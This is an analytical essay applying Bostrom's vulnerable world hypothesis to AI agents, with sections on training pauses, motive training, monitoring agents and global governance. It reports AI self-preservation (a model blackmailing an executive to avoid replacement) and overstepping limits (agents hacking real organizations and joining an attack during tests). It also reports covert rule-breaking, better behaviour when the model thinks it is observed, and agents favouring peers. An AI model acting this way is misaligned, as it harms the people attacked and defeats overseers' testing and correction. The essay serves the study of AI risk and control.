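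Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was postponing pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its parameters from theft. Amodei said the delay would continue if progress was not good enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

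Anthropic used the pause partly to move engineers from capabilities work to safety work. But smaller-scale research continued (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026), and Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, a company improving at 1.9 times its old rate would still average almost 1.7 times the old rate over the year.

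Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If each new model helps to build the next in 45 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 31 percent, while a 90-day wait could triple it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model while they waited.

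Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously punish the company for it.

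These cases show that a developer can stop expensive work without waiting for its rivals, at least for days or weeks, but not that developers would permanently give up a profitable technology. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he believes it can be built safely, or say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country.

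In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose something closer to relinquishment. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they also want to keep building smarter AI. A lasting limit would slow AI's discovery of black balls more than an 11-day pause would, but it would have to bind developers that wanted to exceed it.

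How much a delay helps also depends on what people do during it. Amodei would spend the time on better operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. This work would make agents less likely to misuse a pathogen or help someone else do so. It does not include physical defenses such as air filters, so other people would have to use the same weeks to prepare for an attack.

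### Why halving the number of destroyers achieves little

Changing motives could protect people even from a weapon that somebody has already invented. For Type-1 vulnerabilities, however, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many destroyers a future black ball would require. If it required hundreds of thousands, the residual might already be too small, and if it required only one, half of a large residual would still be more than enough. Halving the residual matters only if its size is between one and two times the number required.

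A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose 1,000 people would use a weapon, and each could kill between one million and eight billion people, with every tenfold range in between equally likely. Suppose also that devastation requires 1.2 billion deaths and that each attack kills different people.

| People willing to use the weapon | Deaths each must cause | Chance the weapon is destructive enough |
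|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 million | 98% |
| 500 | 2.4 million | 90% |
| 33 | 36 million | 60% |
| 1 | 1.2 billion | 21% |
| 0 | not applicable | 0% |

Halving the group lowers the risk by about 8 percent. Even with only one person left, more than a fifth of the risk remains. Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could shrink the group enough to matter.

He makes an exception for the first few years after an invention, when using it may still require rare skills or equipment. If only the staff of certain biology laboratories could make a pathogen, screening job applicants more closely could keep out a destructive person. This would give people time to find more lasting protection before the method became easy.

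### What training can change

AI agents get their dispositions from training, so a developer does not have to persuade each of them separately. If a million sessions run on one model, a single change to its parameters can alter them all. A developer could also cut the share of agents willing to cause harm by much more than half.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured such a change in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to consult written principles against deception before acting. They then tested the models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, in situations unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

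That is about a thirtyfold reduction. In the table, reducing the number of destroyers by the same factor lowers the chance of devastation from 98 to 60 percent, much more than halving their number does. But lying in a test is very different from mass murder, and nobody has shown that training would reduce agents' willingness to do each by the same factor. Even at a rate of 0.4 percent, agents would take 4,000 covert actions in a million similar situations.

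The models may also have behaved better partly because they recognized the tests, a possibility Schoen and colleagues could not rule out. The researchers found that the models often mentioned being evaluated and that this awareness reduced covert actions.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem. The study put 16 models in fictional companies where they faced replacement or had goals that conflicted with the company's. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement. It did so in 55.1 percent of cases when it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent when it said it was being tested. The scenarios were contrived and left the models few other options, so these are not rates for ordinary use. But the difference suggests that good behavior in a test can be a poor guide to behavior elsewhere.

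Incidents in 2026 give more realistic but less precise evidence. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three real organizations. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test, and Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked one. The rate of three organizations in 141,000 runs may understate how often Claude hacks outside organizations when it can, because it could do so only in runs that gave it a way to reach one.

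Differences between models suggest that training matters. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions used Mythos 5. But some of the other models may have been too weak to take such actions, so they were not necessarily better behaved. Newer models do not always behave better, either. In September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about unauthorized behavior.

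### When training goes wrong or serves the wrong person

A developer that can correct every copy of an agent at once can also spread a single mistake to all of them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A developer that corrected one bad habit might likewise cause another without noticing.

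A correction also reaches only the copies the developer controls. People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep the old version or train the restraint out of it. Other developers may have different aims, and a state that wants agents to build weapons will not train them to refuse.

A more basic difficulty is that training every agent to obey its principal would leave the human apocalyptic residual intact. Developers therefore have to train agents to refuse some orders, and somebody has to decide which ones. Almost everyone would want an agent to refuse to make a pandemic virus, but people would disagree much more about whether it should refuse to fight in a war or to help a company replace its workers.

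### Where better motives would help most

Training agents' motives could help most with Type-2b vulnerabilities, where harm depends on what most actors do. If a few developers supply most of the agents, retraining those agents could bring the share that act harmfully well below half, as long as the developers accept losing some customers.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, only a few powerful actors' motives have to change. Bostrom notes that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks this would be hard to achieve, but easier than changing almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual. AI advisers might help if developers trained them to question ambiguous warnings and look for peaceful explanations. But a government could replace an adviser it found too timid, and it would be unlikely to buy military agents that might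 refuse to defend the country.

Training agents' motives would help least against Type-1 vulnerabilities, because an attacker needs only one model that is able and willing to help make the weapon. Training could still help while only a few closed models were capable of the work, much as screening laboratory staff does in Bostrom's paper. That protection would last until a less restricted model caught up.

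Type-0 accidents can result from too little caution, but not from bad motives. Bostrom thinks greater caution could help if the actor about to take the risk had it and less cautious actors did not soon take the same risk. Developers could train research agents to stop when a dangerous experiment depends on an untested assumption, and one update could spread that habit to thousands of laboratories. The habit would not help if the agents failed to notice the assumption.

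## Policing AI agents and governing the states and firms that run them

Shaping agents' motives through training does nothing about an open-weight model that somebody has retrained, or about a person who wants to misuse one. Bostrom's other two stabilizers, preventive policing and global governance, leave motives as they are and try to stop people and states from acting on them. He thinks major changes in both may be the only way to get general protection against black balls, rather than protection against one kind at a time.

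### What each stabilizer covers

To provide general protection, preventive policing would have to stop even people no punishment could deter, and global governance would have to work even when a state would gain by breaking an agreement or refusing to join.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Essential | Essential if some states won't police their own territory |
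| Type-2a | Little direct help, and may make things worse | Essential |
| Type-2b | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Essential if some states refuse to do their part |
| Type-0 | Helps only if somebody notices the risk | Helps only if somebody notices the risk |

Ordinary enforcement is usually enough for Type-2b vulnerabilities because harms such as emissions build up slowly. A state can punish polluters afterwards, and it matters little if a few escape punishment. Bostrom describes an exception called "runaway mob", in which a mob grows by killing everyone who refuses to join. An invention that made criminal organizations much easier to expand might call for police powers that no state has ever had. AI agents could be such an invention because a gang that uses them can expand without recruiting anyone.

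Some vulnerabilities require both preventive policing and global governance. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that failed to monitor its population would endanger every other country, even if it had an admirable reason, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 percent chance of setting up adequate policing, the chance that all of them would do so would be only 14 percent, so somebody would have to compel the rest.

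### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. Its cameras and microphones point in several directions and constantly upload video and sound, and AI interprets the wearer's movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the AI forwards the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them.

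If the system cost about US$140 per person per year, monitoring all eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion, less than 1 percent of world GDP. Bostrom suggests that the system could save money overall, because it might nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on courts and prisons. Staffing might also be manageable. If the AI wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer spent five minutes on each alert, the work would take about 230,000 officers working eight-hour shifts each day.

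A state could start with one of the smaller measures Bostrom mentions, such as tagging only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" or keeping people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment. He also describes a harsher policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

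Even the full system would work only against some black balls, depending on how long an attack takes to prepare, whether cameras can see the preparations, and whether those preparations look different from permitted activity. Wiring a battery to a metal object between two sheets of glass is easy to recognize as preparation for an attack, but growing cells in a laboratory may be medical research.

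### When the suspects are software

Agents are in some ways much easier to police than people. An agent on a company's servers acts only through computers that can record everything it does, so monitoring it doesn't require a wearable camera. If the company suspects misbehavior, it can pause a session within seconds and resume it if the suspicion was wrong, whereas an innocent prisoner never gets the lost time back. Developers therefore already have more power over the agents they host than any police force has over citizens.

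Monitoring AI agents intrudes on privacy less than monitoring people directly, but it still intrudes, because an agent's records contain information about the person it works for. An agent that answers someone's email, books her medical appointments and manages her savings needs information about all three. As people delegate more to agents, monitoring the agents becomes more like monitoring the people themselves.

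Agents are also harder to police because their parameters are a file that somebody can copy and run in another country. Police can stop a human attacker by arresting him, but a company that shuts down one session of an agent does not stop the other copies. A copy on private hardware may leave no record with any company.

If careful hosts run 99 percent of a population of 100 million agents, a million agents are still unwatched. Watching 99 percent is probably enough to prevent a Type-2b harm, which depends on what most agents do, but in a case like bio-doom the unwatched million could cause the catastrophe. Even perfect policing of agents would not stop a person who could make the weapon without an agent's help.

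### Names, customers, incidents and chips

An agent identifier would work somewhat like a license plate. A bank, a laboratory or another agent could use it to find out which model it is dealing with, who hosts the session and, perhaps only after a court order, who the principal is. If an agent misbehaved, the host could use the session number to stop that session, and others running the same model would know from its name that their copies might misbehave too. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, the model's name would have been more useful than the session number, because one model accounted for nearly all the runs with unsanctioned actions. Identifiers can't stop an agent that has none, but if most legitimate agents carried one, businesses could refuse to deal with agents that didn't.

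Customer checks require companies to screen the people who buy what an attacker would need. Bostrom recommends stricter know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers and more background checks on the staff of some laboratories. He would also rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order than let anyone buy a synthesis machine. Similar reasoning favors selling access to a powerful model over publishing its parameters, because a seller can cut off a customer who turns out to be dangerous. Bostrom sees the lack of global coordination as a weakness of existing laboratory controls, because bad actors can look for a country with laxer rules. Bad actors who used AI agents could do that search quickly.

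Incident reporting is especially useful when a model runs as many copies, because a report that one copy broke into a company is a warning about all the others. The European Union requires developers to report such incidents. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November 2026 that the EU still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The European Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

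Reports may also come too late to stop an attack in progress, though they can help prevent similar ones. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have given developers 15 days to report a safety incident. By comparison, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours.

Large computing clusters are easier to track than software because they take up a lot of space, are expensive and use a lot of power. The Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, both cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, that much training would take 32,000 chips about three months. A site that size is hard to hide, but the finished model might run on a single server with eight chips. Tracking clusters therefore works much better against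 secret training than against a stolen or published copy.

Tracking does limit how many agents someone could hide. If one of those servers could run 100 sessions, a million sessions would need 80,000 chips and perhaps 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes use. Hiding a million agents would therefore be difficult, though someone could easily hide a hundred on a single server.

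A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the computation needed to train a model with a given capability halved every year, then in five years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model by training on 1,000 chips for three months. Governments also don't always know where the chips are. Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a bipartisan push in Congress for new investigations and stricter export controls.

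### A million alerts a day

When harmful acts are very rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms, which is known as the base-rate problem. Suppose agents take a billion actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches all ten but also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless actions will raise about a million alerts, and only one in 100,000 will be real.

A state that used such a monitor on people and locked up everyone it flagged would imprison about 100,000 innocent people for each guilty one. Bostrom expects a terrified public to accept a ratio of a hundred to one, which would require lowering the false-alarm rate to one in a million.

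False alarms are far less of a problem with software. If a million agents took the billion actions, each would set off about one false alarm a day. Pausing an agent for a minute each time, while another system checked what it was doing, would take up less than 0.1 percent of its working time.

A second check removes most of the false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same error rate, it would leave about 1,000 harmless actions flagged each day, few enough for people to examine. If the second checker is a copy of the first, it may flag the same harmless actions again. Requiring both checks to agree also lets more harmful actions through. If each check independently catches 90 percent of them, both will flag only 81 percent.

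Missed attacks are the greater problem in a Type-1 vulnerability. If agents attempted ten harmful actions a day, a monitor that caught 99 percent of them would still miss about 36 a year. That would be excellent for fraud detection but disastrous if each missed action released a pandemic virus.

### AI agents as the police

The High-tech Panopticon relies on AI to interpret the video, and AI agents could also replace the human freedom officers. Surveillance would then be cheaper and in one respect less intrusive, since an agent could review a recording and delete it before any person saw it. These agents could also respond as fast as the ones they policed.

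A police force of copies of one AI model would have the same blind spots everywhere, whereas one human officer may notice a crime that another overlooks. Police agents might also be lenient with other agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were generally inclined to help their peers, and an agent with that inclination would be a poor guard. Using several unrelated models would reduce both problems, although different models also make some of the same errors.

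AI police would be dangerous even if they made no mistakes, because they could remove a limit on tyranny. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If the troops had been copies of one obedient model, the plotters would have needed only the cooperation of whoever controlled it.

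Bostrom considers an extreme version of this danger in a note. A sufficiently ruthless ruler might be willing to kill a large part of the population to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually backfire by causing revolts and ruining the economy. Those risks would shrink if a centralized AI police force could reliably suppress resistance and robots could easily replace workers. If several regimes killed their own people on this scale, they could together devastate civilization, which Bostrom calls a special case of a Type-2a vulnerability.

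He adds that a ruler with such a police force could stay in power without mass killing, and that an automated economy could give every citizen a high standard of living for a smaller share of national income. This makes genocide less likely but doesn't protect against permanent oppression, because people who can neither strike nor revolt depend on the ruler's goodwill.

Developers could train police agents to refuse unlawful orders, as good officers do. This would help only if the ruler couldn't replace or retrain the agents. It would also help less if the ruler controlled the courts and could make almost any order lawful.

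### Why policing at home does not prevent war

Domestic policing can't prevent a Type-2a catastrophe, because the state itself has the incentive to attack. In the "safe first strike" scenario, both governments could perfectly control everything within their borders and still see attacking first as their best chance of survival.

Better policing could make wars worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on modern governments' ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. Similarly, a government that had identified every agent on its territory and could give orders to every host could use those agents as an army. Surveillance might instead help keep the peace by making arms treaties easier to verify, but Bostrom thinks a harmful overall effect is at least as plausible unless states have a reliable way to settle their disputes.

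He argues that effective global governance would make the solution trivial, because every state could be forbidden to use the technology destructively. In the "safe first strike" scenario, a global institution could order states to dismantle all nuclear weapons and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them. It could also keep its own arsenal in case somebody did. The hard part is creating an institution that powerful states will obey.

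### Checking that rivals keep their word

An agreement about AI would probably focus on hardware, because inspectors can't count copies of a model file the way they can count warheads or weigh uranium. States could declare their large data centers, limit the size of training runs, and let inspectors check how the chips are used.

Suppose a state has 200 data centers and runs a forbidden project in one of them. Inspectors visit 20 centers at random each month, and a visit to the right one always reveals the project. A project that lasts three months has a 27 percent chance of discovery, and one that lasts a year has a 72 percent chance, so a state that can train faster is less likely to be caught. Inspectors would also miss any data center the state never declared, so they would want to compare the number of chips factories had shipped with the number they could find.

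States may object that thorough inspections would reveal their secrets. AI inspectors might help, because an agent could examine confidential records inside the host country's own facility and report only whether the country had broken the limit. The host could then erase the agent, whereas a human inspector would remember what she had seen. But both sides would have to trust the agent, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it.

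Discovering a violation is useful only if someone can respond in time, whether an international institution or a rival that had threatened to sabotage the project.

### One dominant power or faster bargaining

The world could also get global governance without a treaty. Bostrom notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower could in theory suffice if it were dominant enough to impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency. A state with a large lead in AI might reach that position, but its rivals might attack first. If it succeeded, nobody would be strong enough to correct its mistakes, and nothing would ensure that it used its power only in emergencies. If its administration ran on copies of a single model, one flaw in that model could affect the whole world.

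AI agents might instead help states of similar strength reach an agreement. Bostrom explains that such agreements take a long time because somebody has to explain why they are necessary, answer objections, settle the details and set up institutions. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

Agents could draft and compare thousands of versions of a treaty in a day, but states would still have to ratify it and build an inspectorate. If negotiation took three years and those later steps took seven, making negotiation ten times faster would only shorten the whole process from ten years to about 7.3. Faster bargaining also does little to bring in a state that gains by staying outside the agreement, because an agent that faithfully represents that state will have reason to refuse.

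### Laws and accords at the end of 2026

The European Union has some of the broadest legal powers over AI developers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

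Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats that summer's incidents with AI agents as the first real test of these powers. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, though a spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information.

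It isn't clear that the AI Act covers these incidents, because it contains exemptions for research and the agents were taking part in tests when they attacked other organizations. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers disagree about what the law covers, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The law's scope matters because an agent can do serious harm before its developer releases it as a product.

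The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so states have passed their own. They enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to a trade group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A California law from that year requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026. A Utah AI bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that the bill's author, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

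The White House wants a single national standard. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. As first written, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive.

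Industry representatives object that companies would struggle to follow many different sets of rules and that small businesses would suffer most. A national minimum would help protect against black balls by raising standards in the least regulated states, which an attacker would otherwise choose. Even Fiefia, who defends states' right to regulate AI, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

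In September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In December they agreed on some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for keeping models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. An external auditor might find incidents that a company had missed or preferred not to report. But each company hires its own auditor, and because the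 accord is voluntary, a company could ignore the auditor's findings.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Trump's Treasury Secretary* (Mint) reports that the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. If one country's agents attacked the other without authorization, their government could use such a channel to explain this before the other country retaliated.

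US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement released after the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even a written promise might mean little in a crisis, since an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation can barely exercise judgment. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The two governments have begun to discuss AI, but neither has accepted an authority that could stop it from using AI destructively.

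### The case against surveillance and world government

Bostrom spends little time on the arguments against his two stabilizers because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to assume the arguments are weak. Surveillance that could stop any plot to destroy a city could also stop any plot to overthrow a dictator. A majority could use it to impose its views on people whom anonymity now protects. People who know that everything they say is recorded may become cautious and conventional. This could make the world less safe as well as less free, because avoiding a Type-0 accident may depend on someone being willing to tell the authorities they are wrong.

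A world government would also be dangerous because there would be no alternative to it. Today, people can sometimes leave a badly governed country, and they can see how other countries do better. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, people would have nowhere to go, and the regime might never let anyone try another system. A world government would also be more remote from its citizens than national governments are. Some people would consider it less legitimate, and it could drift from the public interest.

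A government could also abuse the hypothesis by demanding drastic powers against a black ball that it refuses to describe because describing it would spread the method. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland published secrets of the hydrogen bomb, arguing that secrecy let the nuclear establishment keep producing these weapons. His argument is good where outsiders can't easily use the secret, but in the "easy nukes" scenario people would use what was published to destroy cities.

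Perhaps the most serious objection is that a global police system might do more harm than it prevents. Civilization could recover from the death of 15 percent of humanity, but it might never recover from a worldwide tyranny with perfect surveillance. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a black ball will devastate civilization this century, and that a global police system would cut this to 1 percent but create a 5 percent chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who thought permanent tyranny was as bad as devastation would accept the system, but someone who thought it was twice as bad would not.

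Bostrom argues that his hypothesis is an additional reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he does not claim to have defeated these objections. He argues that it supports fairly narrow powers. States would need to be able to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes, and a global institution to settle disputes that could devastate civilization.

Bostrom argues that if the world waits until a black ball appears, there may not be time to respond. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but the warning could be as short as hours or days, for instance if a popular blogger explained how anyone could turn a laboratory's published result into a weapon. The world also can't count on cooperating quickly once a threat is obvious. It has spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, and decades of fear produced only limited disarmament. The Montreal Protocol, which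 succeeded in addressing damage to the ozone layer, is a more hopeful precedent.

A state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that a government might install cameras in every home and use them lawfully for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and a worse government could later use them.

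To reduce this risk, Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which the system can't operate without the permission of several independent bodies, and each official sees only the information they legitimately need. If three bodies each had a 10 percent chance of falling under a tyrant's control, and these chances were independent, the chance of all three falling would be 0.1 percent. But if each body also wrongly refused 5 percent of urgent requests, together they would block about 14 percent. The chances of capture may not be independent, since a tyrant who controls one body can use it against the others. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to an effective system that is hard to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

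He also argues that a careful surveillance system begun in calm times could reduce the risk of tyranny by making a hasty, more dangerous one unnecessary later. This is persuasive if a crisis is likely and people would then demand surveillance anyway, but if no crisis comes, people will have accepted some risk of tyranny for no benefit.

The case for preparing early is stronger for policing agents than for watching people. Agent identifiers, incident reports and registers of large data centers would take years to set up, and they would help against ordinary fraud and hacking even if no black ball appeared. They would also be much less useful to a tyrant than a camera around every person's neck. But they would do little to stop someone who needed no agent or who ran one on private hardware, so they could not replace the High-tech Panopticon in the cases Bostrom had in mind.
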